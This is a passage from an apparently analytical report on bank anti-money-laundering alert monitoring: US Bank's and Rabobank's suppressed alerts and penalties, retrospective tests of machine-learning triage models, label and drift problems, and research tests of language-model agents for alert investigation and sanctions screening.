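Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the testing instead. FinCEN concluded that the bank did so because the results kept showing a problem it wasn't fixing. In 2009, the officer in charge had written that a regulator could easily argue that the tests should lead the bank to review more alerts.

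Below-threshold testing can miss crime even at a bank that acts on the results. It samples only cases that score just below the threshold, so a clean result is weak evidence about types of crime that score very low. It also can't detect activity that never enters the monitoring software. US Bank let non-customers send money by Western Union from its branches but left those transfers out of the system, so no threshold test could have found them.

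### What the look-back found

US Bank later had to re-examine part of its past activity. The main exercise reanalysed transactions from the six months before the bank removed its limits and stopped handling Western Union transfers for non-customers. Regulators and the bank have published several results, which overlap and don't add up to a total:

| What the bank re-examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Activity hidden by alert limits, mostly six-month periods in 2013 and 2014 | 1,528 late SARs on over $318 million |
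| Western Union transfers over six months | over $12 million in suspicious transactions |
| High-risk customers, May 2014 to April 2015 | more than 136 late SARs |
| The main look-back as a whole | 24,179 further alerts and 2,121 SARs |

The last row comes from facts that US Bank admitted. It shows about one SAR for every 11 alerts (8.8%), roughly twice the ratio at the 19 large banks. On this evidence, the bank's hidden alerts were more likely to lead to a SAR than the alerts most large banks review. The true difference may be smaller, because a bank re-examining its own failures under a regulator's supervision has good reason to file when in doubt.

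The rate is also far below the 50% from the earlier tests. This isn't surprising, because the tests took the cases closest to the limits, where one would expect the most suspicious hidden activity, while the look-back included cases much further from them. Several look-back alerts could also have led to a single report, which would lower the rate.

The limits had lasted for about five years and the look-back mostly covered six months, so the bank probably missed several times as many SARs as the look-back found. A separate check showed that wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers (some possibly counted more than once) triggered alerts in June 2013, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of those customers.

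The savings were small compared with the eventual penalty. At $150 each, reviewing the 24,179 alerts on time would have cost about $3.6 million, and five years at that volume would have cost $36 million. FinCEN's penalty was $185 million. But only banks that get caught pay penalties, and nobody knows how many others have saved money this way without being penalized.

The OCC had warned US Bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff, so employees took care not to mention the bank's caps on alerts. When new officials arrived in 2012 to run the anti-money-laundering programme, the chief compliance officer and others discouraged them from removing or disclosing the caps, and claimed that the regulators already knew. The next year, employees prepared slides warning the chief executive about the caps, but the chief compliance officer deleted the references to them.

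An independent check of the monitoring system might have exposed all this earlier. In 2008 the OCC found that the bank had never validated the system (tested whether it worked as intended). By 2010 someone had validated it, but the OCC found that he wasn't independent, because his main job was looking after it. The bank didn't bring in anyone else at that time.

FinCEN eventually imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the violations. According to Paul, Weiss (2020), FinCEN reasoned that someone in his position should have known about the action against Wachovia and should have asked whether it applied to US Bank.

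### Exemptions that ignore new activity

US Bank also limited alerts with what it called the 90-day rule. After an account triggered an alert, the Queries generated no new alerts on it for 90 days, even if the later activity was highly suspicious or the first alert had led to a SAR. In 2013 the bank reviewed the rule's effect on only three Queries and found that it had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

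Such a rule is meant to spare analysts repetition, because monitoring software can raise the same alert on the same customer week after week. But if a customer triggered an alert by depositing $9,900 on Monday and again on Tuesday, he could then deposit $9,900 every day for the next three months without triggering another from the same monitoring rules. Hibernation would spare analysts the same repetition without leaving this gap, since his next deposit would bring the alert back.

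Rabobank's US subsidiary exempted customers more openly. It had three people to review about 2,300 alerts, and two of them handled more than 100 investigations a month, according to JD Supra's *Rabobank Coughs Up $368 Million*. In its guilty plea, the bank admitted creating a "Verified List". ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, describes the list as a way round the reporting requirements and says employees were told not to investigate customers further once they were on it. Paul, Weiss' *Rabobank Pleads Guilty to Obstructing OCC Supervision* adds that the bank treated these customers as non-suspicious even when their transactions differed from previous levels.

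That last detail caused much of the harm. In June 2010 Mexico announced limits on the dollar cash that its banks could accept, and cash deposits rose sharply at Rabobank's branches in Southern California. The branch two blocks from the border became the bank's best performer in the state. Monitoring software is meant to detect sudden changes in customers' deposits, and Rabobank's did flag activity of this kind, but the list gave employees a reason to ignore the alerts.

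Exempting some customers from review can be sensible, since an analyst learns little by rechecking a restaurant's usual weekend takings. But those deposits are harmless because they follow a steady pattern, so the exemption should end when the pattern changes. Rabobank instead exempted customers by name. A triage model trained on analysts' past decisions could repeat this error without anyone keeping a list, if it gives customers low scores simply because the bank has always closed their alerts.

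## Retrospective tests of triage models on bank alerts

A bank can test a triage model on alerts that its analysts have closed or reported. The model scores each old alert, and the bank counts how many of the reported ones would have fallen below the cut-off for dismissal. In the best published tests, models removed about 40–80% of the harmless alerts and still passed on 90–95% of the reported ones. But the tests treat the analysts' past decisions as correct, and some were surely wrong.

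### Building the model

The bank starts with a table of past alerts, one per row. One column, called the label, holds the analysts' decision, 1 if they filed a SAR and 0 if they didn't. The other columns, called features, hold what the bank knew when the alert came up. The model learns to predict the label from the features.

In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (2020), Jullum, Løland and colleagues describe a model they built for DNB, Norway's largest bank. They started with 30 features on the background of the sender and receiver, such as age group, nationality, industry and years as a customer. Another 1,716 summarise the sender's and receiver's transactions over the previous two months, by currency and type. Three describe the transaction itself, and 18 record how often earlier transactions by the same people led to an alert, a case or a report. After they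 recoded some features and removed those that never varied, about 1,100 remained.

Eddin and colleagues added features from the network of counterparties. The simplest count how many accounts sent money to the alerted account and how many received money from it, then do the same for its counterparties. For a more elaborate set, they followed transfers at random from the alerted account 50 times. Each walk ended when it reached an account already known to be suspicious or ran out of transfers. The share of walks that found a suspicious account and the number of steps they took were both used as features.

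Gradient boosting is the usual method for turning these features into a score. It builds small decision trees one after another, fitting each to correct the errors of the trees before it. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the bank picks the cut-off for dismissal.

In a fair test, researchers train the model on earlier months and test it on later ones, because a model in live use can learn only from past data. Eddin and colleagues trained on the oldest 60% of their data, compared 50 models on the next 10% and tested on the last 30%. Researchers should also use the middle period to choose the cut-off. If they choose it after seeing the test results, they get a better figure than a bank could have obtained at the time. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a study on simulated payments, calls this "leakage presented as a cost figure".

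A model's score can overstate the probability that an alert is reportable. Reported alerts are rare, so developers often train on data with a higher share of them, which pushes every score up. Suppose a model trains on one reportable alert for every five harmless ones, while the live ratio is one to 19, as at the example bank. A score of 0.02 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.5%, not 2%.

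In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one way to adjust for this. They built a model to find money mules (people whose accounts pass on stolen money) at OCBC, a Singaporean bank, and fitted a curve on held-out data so that about 80% of customers who score 0.8 are mules. This correction holds only for data with the same mix of mules and ordinary customers, so the held-out data must resemble the live data.

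### Results at three banks

Jullum and colleagues trained their model on transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on 4,967 transactions from the following six months. Of these, 2,557 had raised an alert, and DNB had reported 147. The other 2,410 were random transactions that had never raised an alert. Reviewing the highest scores first, analysts would have had to check 31.5% of the test set to find 95% of the reported transactions, or 20.3% to find 80%. That is 36% and 51% less work, respectively, than with DNB's own process adjusted to find the same share.

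Those savings aren't quite triage results, because a triage model scores only alerts and nearly half the transactions in this test set had never raised one. But the published counts allow a minimum estimate for alerts alone. At 95% capture, analysts would check 1,565 transactions, including 140 of the 147 reported ones. Even if the other 1,425 were all alerts, the model would have left 985 of the 2,410 unreported alerts (41%) below the cut-off. The same calculation at 80% capture gives 63%.

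The 95% capture rate depends on where the seven lowest-scoring reports happened to fall. With only 147 reports, the rate at the same cut-off in another six months could easily be anywhere from 90% to 98%, even if nothing about the customers changed. Jullum and colleagues advise care with this measure for that reason.

Eddin and colleagues, several of whom work for the software vendor Feedzai, got a better result on alerts from their unnamed bank. When they fixed the share of harmless alerts reaching an analyst at 20%, a model with only account-history features caught nearly 80% of the suspicious accounts. Adding counterparty counts raised that share by 11.6 percentage points, adding the random walks raised it by 13.4, and adding both raised it by 15.5.

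The random walks require the bank to know overnight which accounts are suspicious, but investigations take weeks. When Eddin and colleagues imposed a seven-day delay and used the model's own predictions in place of the missing findings, the gain from the walks fell to at most 6.4 points, and the walks added nothing once the model had the counterparty counts. The test therefore suggests a realistic capture rate a little above 90%. Even this may overstate the benefit of the network features, because the data count both ends of each suspicious transfer, so suspicious accounts always come in connected pairs.

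The Norwegian Computing Center, which worked with DNB on the 2020 model, has since developed network-based risk models, according to its *Data-driven anti-money laundering*.

Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Qualifying and raising anti-money laundering alarms with deep learning*, applied neural networks both to sorting alarms and to raising new ones. Jensen works at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. Outsiders can't check this kind of research because banks can't publish their customers' transactions. To address this, Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, fitted a statistical model to 20,000 real Spar Nord alerts and used it to generate SynthAML, a public set of 20,000 artificial alerts with over 16 million transactions.

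The SynthAML study checked whether its artificial alerts were useful by training six kinds of model on alerts from 2020 and testing them on alerts from 2021. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reported alert scores higher than a randomly chosen dismissed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The best model reached 0.756 when trained and tested on real alerts, but the best reached only 0.645 when trained on artificial alerts and tested on real ones. The methods that did better on the artificial alerts also did better on the real ones, so SynthAML can help researchers choose between methods, but a model trained on it isn't ready for use in a bank.

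Jensen and colleagues don't give a capture rate for a particular cut-off, but the AUC allows a rough estimate of the share of harmless alerts that a model can dismiss. If the scores of reported and dismissed alerts follow bell curves of equal width, that share at 95% capture is Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUC of 0.756, this is 25%. For DNB's model, which had an AUC of 0.822 on alerts, the formula gives 37%, slightly below the minimum of 41% from the actual counts.

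The features probably explain much of the difference between the banks. The Spar Nord test used 56 simple statistics, such as the mean and the largest cash deposit, and no information about the customer or the counterparties. A plain logistic regression did almost as well on these (0.747) as boosted trees. But adding information about counterparties improved Eddin and colleagues' model considerably.

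Applied to the example bank's 500 reportable and 9,500 harmless alerts, the results look like this:

| Test | Capture rate | Harmless alerts dismissed | All alerts dismissed | Reportable among them | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jullum and colleagues | 95% | at least 41% | 3,900 | 25 | 0.6% |
| Jullum and colleagues | 80% | at least 63% | 6,100 | 100 | 1.6% |
| Eddin and colleagues | 90% | 80% | 7,650 | 50 | 0.7% |
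| Jensen and colleagues, by the formula | 95% | 25% | 2,400 | 25 | 1.0% |

In these rows, the example bank's invented model, which dismisses 63% of harmless alerts at 94% capture, is better than DNB's minimum and worse than Eddin and colleagues' result. The rows don't show which method is best, because the banks, rules and customers differ and the studies score different things (transactions, accounts on a given day, and alerts).

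These tests are old, but their methods are less dated than their data, since OCBC's 2026 model uses the same boosting software as the 2021 model. Recent work at banks has mostly moved from sorting the alerts that rules produce to replacing the rules. OCBC's model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and picks out those worth an analyst's time, and Intesa Sanpaolo has tested a replacement for its rules on cash. These newer tests mainly add evidence about labels and about activity that the rules miss.

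### Where to put the cut-off

A bank can derive its cut-off from costs, rather than from a round capture rate such as 95%, by applying the earlier cost rule to each alert separately. Under that rule, it would dismiss an alert when *p*, the probability that the alert is reportable, is below *c* / *L*, the cost of a review divided by the harm from a miss.

With a $50 review and a $10,000 miss, the cut-off is 0.5%. The $50 is an assumption, though not an outlandish one: *KONTOGRAPH* assumes €35 per investigation. The cost of a miss is much harder to pin down. Most SARs never start an investigation, and a few help to convict someone years later, so reasonable people could differ by a factor of ten in either direction. The cut-off moves by the same factor:

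| Cost of a miss | Cut-off | Saved by dismissing 6,000 alerts | Cost of the 30 misses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | $300,000 | $30,000 | +$270,000 |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | $300,000 | $300,000 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 0.05% | $300,000 | $3,000,000 | −$2,700,000 |

If missing a reportable alert causes $1,000 of harm, reviewing all 10,000 alerts would only break even, since it would cost $500,000 and prevent $500,000 of harm. If the harm is $100,000, the bank may dismiss only alerts with less than a one in 2,000 chance of being reportable. To check that a model can identify such alerts, the bank would need tens of thousands of past decisions on very low-scoring alerts, but DNB's whole test contained only 2,557 alerts. A bank that takes the higher figure seriously probably shouldn't dismiss any alert based on its score.

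In the middle row, the savings equal the harm, but the bank has dismissed too many alerts. The cut-off applies to each alert, whereas the example bank's miss rate of 0.5% is an average over all dismissed alerts. Suppose the 4,000 lowest-scoring alerts contain 8 reportable ones and the next 2,000 contain the other 22. Dismissing the first 4,000 saves $200,000 and does $80,000 of harm. Dismissing the next 2,000 saves $100,000 but does $220,000 of harm, because 1.1% of them are reportable, so the bank should have stopped at about 4,000.

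The published tests have the same problem. At the capture rates in the earlier table, the average miss rates are about 0.6% to 1.6%, so if a miss costs $10,000, each dismissal would save $50 but do $60 or more of harm. DNB's true miss rate may be somewhat lower, since the 41% is a minimum. A bank that accepts these cost estimates would have to dismiss fewer alerts than most of the tests imply, which would reduce the headline savings.

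With a single *L*, every missed case also counts as equally harmful, even though missing a restaurant owner who keeps his takings off the books does less harm than missing payments to a terrorist group. A bank can set a separate *L* for each monitoring rule, which gives each rule its own cut-off, but it then has to defend more numbers that nobody can measure.

In practice, whether a model is worth using often depends on staffing. OCBC's analysts can investigate about 100 cases a week, and its cut-off score of 0.8, which Zhang and colleagues chose because it best balances precision against recall, produces a queue of roughly that size. When analysts can't read every alert, the fair comparison is between the reportable alerts a model misses and those that would go unread without it. The example bank leaves 1,000 alerts unread each month, about 50 of them reportable if they resemble the rest.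 If the bank used a model no better than the Spar Nord one to select which 1,000 to leave, the bell-curve formula gives an estimate of only about six reportable alerts among them. A mediocre model can therefore be well worth using to order an overloaded queue, even if it is too weak to justify dismissing thousands of alerts that analysts had time to read.

### When the labels are wrong

In all of this, *p* comes from a model trained to predict whether an analyst would file a SAR. Its training data include decisions by analysts who had too many alerts to read properly.

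Suppose the example bank's analysts had filed on only 400 of the 500 reportable alerts and closed the other 100 by mistake. A model that captures 95% of the recorded reports captures 380. If it also dismisses all 100 of the wrongly closed alerts, its true capture rate is 76%. If it passes them all on, the rate is 96%. The retrospective test shows 95% in both cases, and any of the 100 that the model passes on count as false positives.

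The cost rule has to change as well. If analysts miss a fifth of reportable alerts of every kind, an alert that the model scores at 0.4% has a 0.5% probability of being reportable, and the bank can lower its cut-off from 0.5% to 0.4% to correct for this. But mistakes are seldom spread so evenly. At Rabobank they were concentrated among customers on the "Verified List". DNB's features based on the outcomes of earlier alerts are presumably useful predictors, but they could carry a past mistake about such a customer into the score for the next alert.

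Labelling a harmless transaction as suspicious does less damage than missing a case of laundering. *AMLgentex* (2025), a tool for simulating money laundering, is designed partly to reproduce label errors, and according to its documentation, investigators may flag a transaction simply out of caution. A model trained on these defensive reports sends more harmless alerts to analysts, which wastes their time but doesn't hide any laundering.

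The direct remedy is to have experienced investigators redo a sample of old alerts in full before training. This is slow, and two careful investigators may still disagree about what counts as suspicious. Banks can also use labels from outside, as OCBC did when it combined police orders to seize the proceeds of crime with cases its own investigators had confirmed. A seizure order is much stronger evidence than an analyst's opinion, but it exists only for people the police have already found. OCBC's features also include the number of police orders a customer has received, so anyone using this design has to count only orders that came before the date of the score. Otherwise the count could include the same order that supplies the label.

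Another option is to count more cases as positive. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurance claims, the laundering labels came from limited investigations that the insurer conducted without the customer's knowledge and without systematic feedback from the authorities. Models trained only on those labels performed worst. Models trained with every investigated claim counted as positive, including ordinary fraud, ranked the laundering claims better. A bank could do the same with alerts that reached the case stage and went no further, of which DNB had 1,036 in its training data. That would help with cases that investigators closed too readily, but not with alerts that first-level analysts closed too hastily.

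*AMLgentex* lets users test how much label errors worsen a model's results, either by flipping a chosen share of labels at random or by wrongly flagging accounts connected to known launderers. However, users have to supply the error rates, and the banks that most need the simulation are those that don't know their own.

### When dismissed alerts stop producing labels

Once the software starts dismissing alerts, it also changes the data used to train its successor. The example bank's analysts review 4,000 alerts a month instead of 10,000, and no person reviews the other 6,000. If the bank leaves these out of the next training set, almost 12% of the alerts in the set are reportable, and the new model learns nothing about low-scoring alerts. The bank could instead label all 6,000 harmless, but that would mislabel the 30 reportable ones, the cases the first model found hardest, and train the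 new model to dismiss similar alerts.

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. It also occurs in medicine, where only the patients a doctor sends for a test get a result. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, hiring, policing and credit.

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) examined this problem in fraud-detection models that were repeatedly retrained. In fraud detection, outcomes are missing for flagged cases rather than dismissed ones, because a company that blocks a payment as fraudulent never learns whether it was. The researchers trained and tested models over four periods, each a month later than the last, adding the labels that the previous model had distorted. False-positive rates initially differed only slightly between customer groups, but the models became less fair as the distorted labels accumulated. A triage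 model could go wrong in much the same way if it dismissed nearly all alerts on one kind of customer.

In the DNB study, Jullum and colleagues trained one version of their model without the alerts that analysts had closed, using only reports and random transactions. Its AUC on alerts was 0.706, compared with 0.822 for the version trained with closed alerts. Software dismissal would remove only low-scoring alerts from the training data, so the loss should be smaller, but the result is a good reason to keep a full record of every closed alert. Jullum and colleagues suspect that developers often train without closed alerts because banks haven't stored them.

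One partial remedy is to use pseudo-labels, which are the model's own estimates of the missing decisions. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* alternates between estimating these labels and retraining the model on them. Eddin and colleagues also used pseudo-labels for recent accounts, and kept about half of the gain that real labels gave. The pseudo-labels worked best when the model treated any score above 0.25 as suspicious, and worse at higher or lower thresholds. Pseudo-labels can't correct a confident mistake, because the model that dismissed an alert would also label it harmless. Only a person who investigates dismissed alerts, preferably ones picked at random, can supply a label that doesn't depend on the model.

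### When behaviour changes

A model trained on last year's alerts may be less reliable this year if customers' behavior has changed. Researchers call such changes concept drift. For example, Mexico's limits on dollar cash in 2010 caused deposits at Rabobank's border branches to rise sharply, and a model trained on the previous year's alerts would have had no example of such a rise.

Testing on later months detects only the drift that occurs within the test period, which was six months in DNB's test. Jensen and colleagues suggest training on one quarter and testing on each following quarter to see how quickly the model's performance declines. They also recommend periodic retraining and active learning, in which analysts label the alerts that the model selects as most useful for its training.

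Retraining needs recent labels, which arrive late. OCBC trains on data that ends eight weeks before each test period and uses those eight weeks for validation. Eddin and colleagues tried label delays of one to 30 days and found that longer delays reduced the capture rate of the models that relied on known suspicious accounts. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) argues that banks can tolerate some delay because reporting deadlines are fairly generous. It proposes placing a second-stage model after a more conservative set of rules and retraining the model in periodic batches. It also warns that banks that automate aggressively, with no person validating the alerts, run a greater risk of fines.

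Retraining also can't recover alerts the software has already dismissed. If a new scheme looks enough like harmless activity to score below the cut-off, no analyst reviews or labels the alert, so the next model doesn't learn to score such alerts higher.

Criminals may produce such schemes on purpose. Someone who knows that a bank flags cash deposits above $7,000 can deposit $6,900. A model with hundreds of features is harder to evade than a single threshold, but a launderer can exploit its scoring patterns without understanding the model. If old accounts with regular salaries get low scores, he can pay the holder of such an account to let him use it.

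Launderers get little feedback to learn from. Banks don't tell customers when they report them, and Jullum and colleagues note that a reported customer may carry on as usual until the authorities act. Customers therefore can't tell a dismissed alert from a reported one, at least for a while. *Searching for Smurfs* (2025) tested whether launderers know banks' alert thresholds and found no sign of it in real data, although the paper acknowledges that a null result can't prove that the controls work. The test also covered only thresholds, and knowledge of what a triage model dismisses might spread differently.

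Banks usually protect these models by keeping their details secret. Researchers at Intesa Sanpaolo, for example, left the amounts for their structuring features out of their paper. But Jensen and colleagues point to many examples of insiders giving criminals information about financial systems, and they recommend designing a system on the assumption that criminals will learn how it works. A bank can follow this advice by having staff alter known laundering cases until the model dismisses them, although this finds only the tricks that the staff think of.

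### Activity that never raised an alert

The capture rate counts only activity that raised an alert, so a triage model could achieve 100% at a bank whose rules miss nearly all suspicious activity.

Intesa Sanpaolo's rules on cash seem to have come close to that. Paoletti, Giobergia and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, counted the SARs that Italian authorities had not dismissed as uninteresting. Over about six months, the bank's rules led to 58 such SARs on cash in the accounts under study. Another 7,164 came from branch managers who had noticed something themselves, and the rules had missed most or all of these. A perfect model for triaging the rules' alerts would therefore have captured less than 1% of the suspicious cash activity that the bank eventually reported. Branch managers see customers and cash in person, so the gap may be smaller for online transfers.

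Adding ordinary transactions to the training data doesn't solve this. DNB's main model was trained partly on 6,891 random transactions that had never raised an alert, all of which the researchers assumed were legitimate. Nearly all of them almost certainly were, but the assumption also teaches the model that transactions the rules didn't flag are harmless.

Anomaly detection uses no labels and looks for accounts that behave unlike the rest, whether or not anyone had flagged them. Paoletti and colleagues began with about 15 million active accounts a month and narrowed them to the roughly one million held by private individuals who had made at least three cash transactions worth €1,000 or more in total. Each month their system picked the 550 most unusual accounts, about as many as the rules had flagged.

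The best of four algorithms found more than 200 of the branch managers' cases, about 3% of them. It missed 45% of the SARs that the rules had caught, including one of the four that the bank rated high-risk. (According to the paper's introduction, the system found all the high-risk cases, but the results table shows that it missed one.) On this evidence, anomaly detection works better as a supplement to the rules than as a replacement for them.

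Bank experts then inspected 100 accounts that the two best algorithms had flagged but nobody had reported. They judged 28 worth a closer look. At this bank, only about 5.7% of the cases that pass such a first look end in a SAR that the authorities pursue, so the 28 might yield one or two such SARs. The other 72 were also unusual, but the explanations included wedding gifts of cash, accounts that mixed personal and business money, and possible wages for undeclared work. Analysts often need more than the transaction record to recognise such explanations.

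## Tests of language models that investigate alerts

A triage model only scores an alert. A language-model agent can also search the customer's file for relevant details, such as a recent marriage, then write up what it finds and recommend closing or escalating the alert. Researchers have tested such systems mainly on artificial data. The systems that dismissed a useful share of alerts also wrongly dismissed between about 2% and 29% of the cases they should have escalated, depending on the test.

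### How an agent works an alert

An agent investigating the customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and again on Tuesday starts with the alert, its instructions and a list of searches it may run. The model requests the account history, and ordinary software fetches it and adds it to the text the model uses to choose its next search. This repeats until the model submits an answer. *AMLBench* (2026), a test built on real cryptocurrency incidents, uses this loop for tracing funds.

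For this depositor, the agent might find no earlier cash deposits, a due-diligence file that describes a student with a part-time job, and a page of the bank's procedure on deposits just under $10,000. It compares these with descriptions of known laundering patterns, and structuring is the closest match. It then writes a short finding that cites the record behind each claim, and recommends escalation. If the file had contained an ordinary explanation, the agent should have recommended closing the alert.

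A triage model works from the same columns of data for every alert, so it can't use a note in the file saying the customer has sold a car. But a bank can test the model's score against past outcomes. An agent may also output a confidence score, but that score needs testing too before the bank can base a cut-off on it. Agents also choose their own searches, so two investigations of similar customers may use different records.

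### Cited evidence and altered facts

In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested a system meant to keep the write-up tied to the evidence. A retrieval program, rather than the model, collects a bundle of numbered items: bank policy, the customer's profile, the rule that raised the alert, the transactions and similar past cases. The model recommends "dismiss", "monitor" or "escalate" and has to cite at least one item in each paragraph of its reasons. It lists contradicting or missing evidence separately. Another program then checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates match them, and sends the write-up back if either check fails.

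The system also runs counterfactual checks, which change a fact the model gave as a reason and run the alert again. Suppose the agent escalates two deposits because both are just under $10,000. The check changes Tuesday's deposit to $900, and a separate set of rules or a small scoring model confirms this should lower the risk. If the agent now recommends dismissal and cites the new amount, the stated reason probably affected the decision. If it still escalates the customer for structuring, something else drove the recommendation. Another version of the check removes a cited item, such as the due-diligence file, to see whether the model stops citing it and adjusts its reasoning.

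Torres and colleagues used SynthAML, the artificial alerts modelled on Spar Nord's, and AMLSim, a simulator that plants laundering patterns among artificial transactions. They counted suspicious alerts as ones to escalate and clearly normal ones as ones to dismiss. Where the data had dates, they built the systems on the oldest 70% of alerts, tuned them on the next 10% and tested them on the rest:

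| Method | Precision | Suspicious alerts escalated | PR-AUC | Citations that exist | Passed the removal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 18% | 78% | 0.41 | – | – |
| Boosted trees | 42% | 66% | 0.63 | – | – |
| Neural network on the payment graph | 46% | 71% | 0.69 | – | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 0.52 | 62% | 39% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 0.71 | 96% | 57% |
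| The same with counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 0.75 | 98% | 76% |

PR-AUC is roughly the average precision over all possible cut-offs, and a perfect system scores 1. The language model on its own did worse than boosted trees, which are much cheaper to run. Most of the full system's improvement came from retrieved evidence. The full system also cut the rate of wrong numbers from 11% to 3% and of invented policy from 14% to 2%, but about 12% of the sentences in its reasons still cited evidence that didn't contain the names or figures in the sentence.

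The full system failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. At that rate, the example bank would fail to escalate 125 of its 500 reportable alerts, compared with the 30 that the bank's invented model dismisses. Some of the 125 might be marked "monitor" instead of "dismiss", but the paper doesn't give the split.

The scores are hard to trust. SynthAML records only the time, direction, type and size of each transaction. It has no customer profiles or counterparties for an agent to look up, so Torres and colleagues had to produce policy documents and case notes themselves. When Jensen and colleagues trained boosted trees on SynthAML, they got an AUC of 0.64 on its later alerts. About 17% of those alerts ended in a report, so under the earlier bell-curve assumption the PR-AUC would be roughly 0.26. Torres and colleagues report a PR-AUC of 0.63 for the same kind of model. The simulator's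 planted patterns may have been much easier to find, but the paper doesn't separate the results by data set. It also doesn't name the language models.

The counterfactual checks are still a good idea, but they are expensive because each one requires running the model again. To save money, Torres and colleagues suggest using the full process only on the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts. That makes sense if people make all the decisions, but if software handles the remaining alerts, it will dismiss them without these checks.

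### Name screening, where misses are easier to count

Banks also compare customers' names with lists of people under sanctions or other restrictions, and a similar name raises an alert. The customer either is the listed person or isn't, so researchers can count misses more reliably than for money laundering.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 11,846 real cases from the payment service TikTok Pay, of which 156 were true matches (*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*). Working alone, the model caught 71% of the true matches and correctly dismissed 65% of the other cases. That comes to about 7,690 dismissals, including 46 true matches. True matches made up only 0.6% of the dismissed cases, close to the example bank's 0.5%, even though the model missed 29% of all true matches.

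He and colleagues then built an agent that reviews its own answer and sends a question to a compliance expert when it rates its confidence as moderate or low. It stores the expert's replies as dated rules for later cases. With a limit of 1,000 questions, the agent found 89% of the matches. With no limit, it sent 3,121 questions, about one for every four cases, and found 94%. It took 25 seconds per case, compared with 12 minutes for a person. Even with no limit it missed nine matches, presumably because it rated its confidence as high, which is a reason for caution about relying on a model to identify its own doubtful cases.

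Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, ran a better-controlled experiment on artificial customers, and fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before seeing any results. The 12,200 customers included 1,200 people from the UK and EU sanctions lists, with many of their names respelled, reordered or mistyped as a Turkish bank might record them. Three models that a bank could run on its own computers applied a 291-word policy. The policy allowed them to dismiss an alert only if the customer's date of birth conflicted with every listed date or the name was clearly a different one. Small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts.

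Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that dismissed alerts only when the dates conflicted. For every 1,000 customers screened, the rule sent 24.4 harmless customers to a second-level investigator, while the models sent 0.6 to 16.9. The models missed 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people who had raised an alert, and the rule missed 1.8%. All three models therefore passed the safety test, which allowed a miss rate up to two percentage points higher than the rule's.

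But the rule shouldn't have missed anyone, because Huyut had meant to give every listed person a compatible date. A programming error had given 21 of them conflicting dates. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody, the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, and none of the models passed the test.

Even at a 2% miss rate, the example bank would miss only 10 of its 500 reportable alerts. It would be unwise to expect so low a rate for money laundering, though. Huyut's models got some cases wrong even with a 291-word policy that settled nearly all of them, and no policy that short can define which cash deposits are suspicious. But Huyut used models of moderate size with their reasoning mode switched off, and larger ones may do better.

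The largest losses of true matches occurred in the name search, before any model reviewed an alert. The search missed 31% of the listed people whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings, and 6.9% of listed people across all kinds of name. Adding a second search, which compared numerical representations of the names' text, cut the overall miss rate to 5.1%.

Huyut suggests letting ordinary software compare the dates and using the model only to judge names, though the experiment didn't test this combination. A bank could divide the work on laundering alerts similarly. Software can add up deposits and count days without error, and the model can read the notes in the file.

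### Models that flag almost everything

Money-laundering tests on artificial data have a different weakness in that their precision figures depend on the share of transactions that are laundering. *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection* (Pirmorad, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 2,000 transactions, half of them laundering. A model that flags every transaction would have a precision of 50% on this set, but 0.125% if one transaction in 800 were laundering.

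Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, weighted their results to correct for this. They gave seven models a description of the accounts and payments around each transaction, and ran every test five times. Without worked examples, six of the models caught 98–100% of the laundering in the main data set, but only by flagging nearly every transaction. Across all seven models, with and without examples, precision was between 0.94 and 1.03 times what flagging every transaction would give. A pair of boosted-tree models caught 57% of the laundering with a precision of 85%, but the researchers used the test answers to set the cut-off, which inflates these figures.

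The language models' near-random precision may reflect the prompts as much as the models, because the prompts didn't say which transaction to judge. In 324 of the 3,753 cases, the transaction wasn't in the prompt at all. A smaller trial with different prompts and stronger models was also discouraging. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's precision was 89–90% on a set in which 89% of the transactions were laundering, so flagging every transaction would have been about as precise.

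A model that flags everything misses little but is useless for triage. Nitarach and colleagues tried to correct this in two models by describing harmless activity in their instructions. They told the models that regular, fixed payments from one account to many recipients were consistent with payroll, and to answer "not suspicious" unless they could name a specific sign of laundering. Precision on the unweighted test set rose by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, while the share of laundering caught fell by 4 to 25 points. Adding a sentence like this to an agent's instructions in effect changes a bank's dismissal threshold, so the bank should test it as carefully as a new cut-off.

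### When the written reasons mislead

Analysts may trust an agent's recommendation because the explanation sounds like one a good investigator would write. Nitarach and colleagues checked 1,000 outputs for the elements of such an explanation: features of the transactions, names of laundering patterns and signs that support those patterns. The check passed 84% of the outputs with a correct verdict, but also 56% of those with a wrong one. One model flagged a harmless transaction and cited a "dominant hub" and "structured repeated amounts". The check only looked for the right vocabulary, so a reviewer with the records open would do better, though perhaps not if they were in a hurry.

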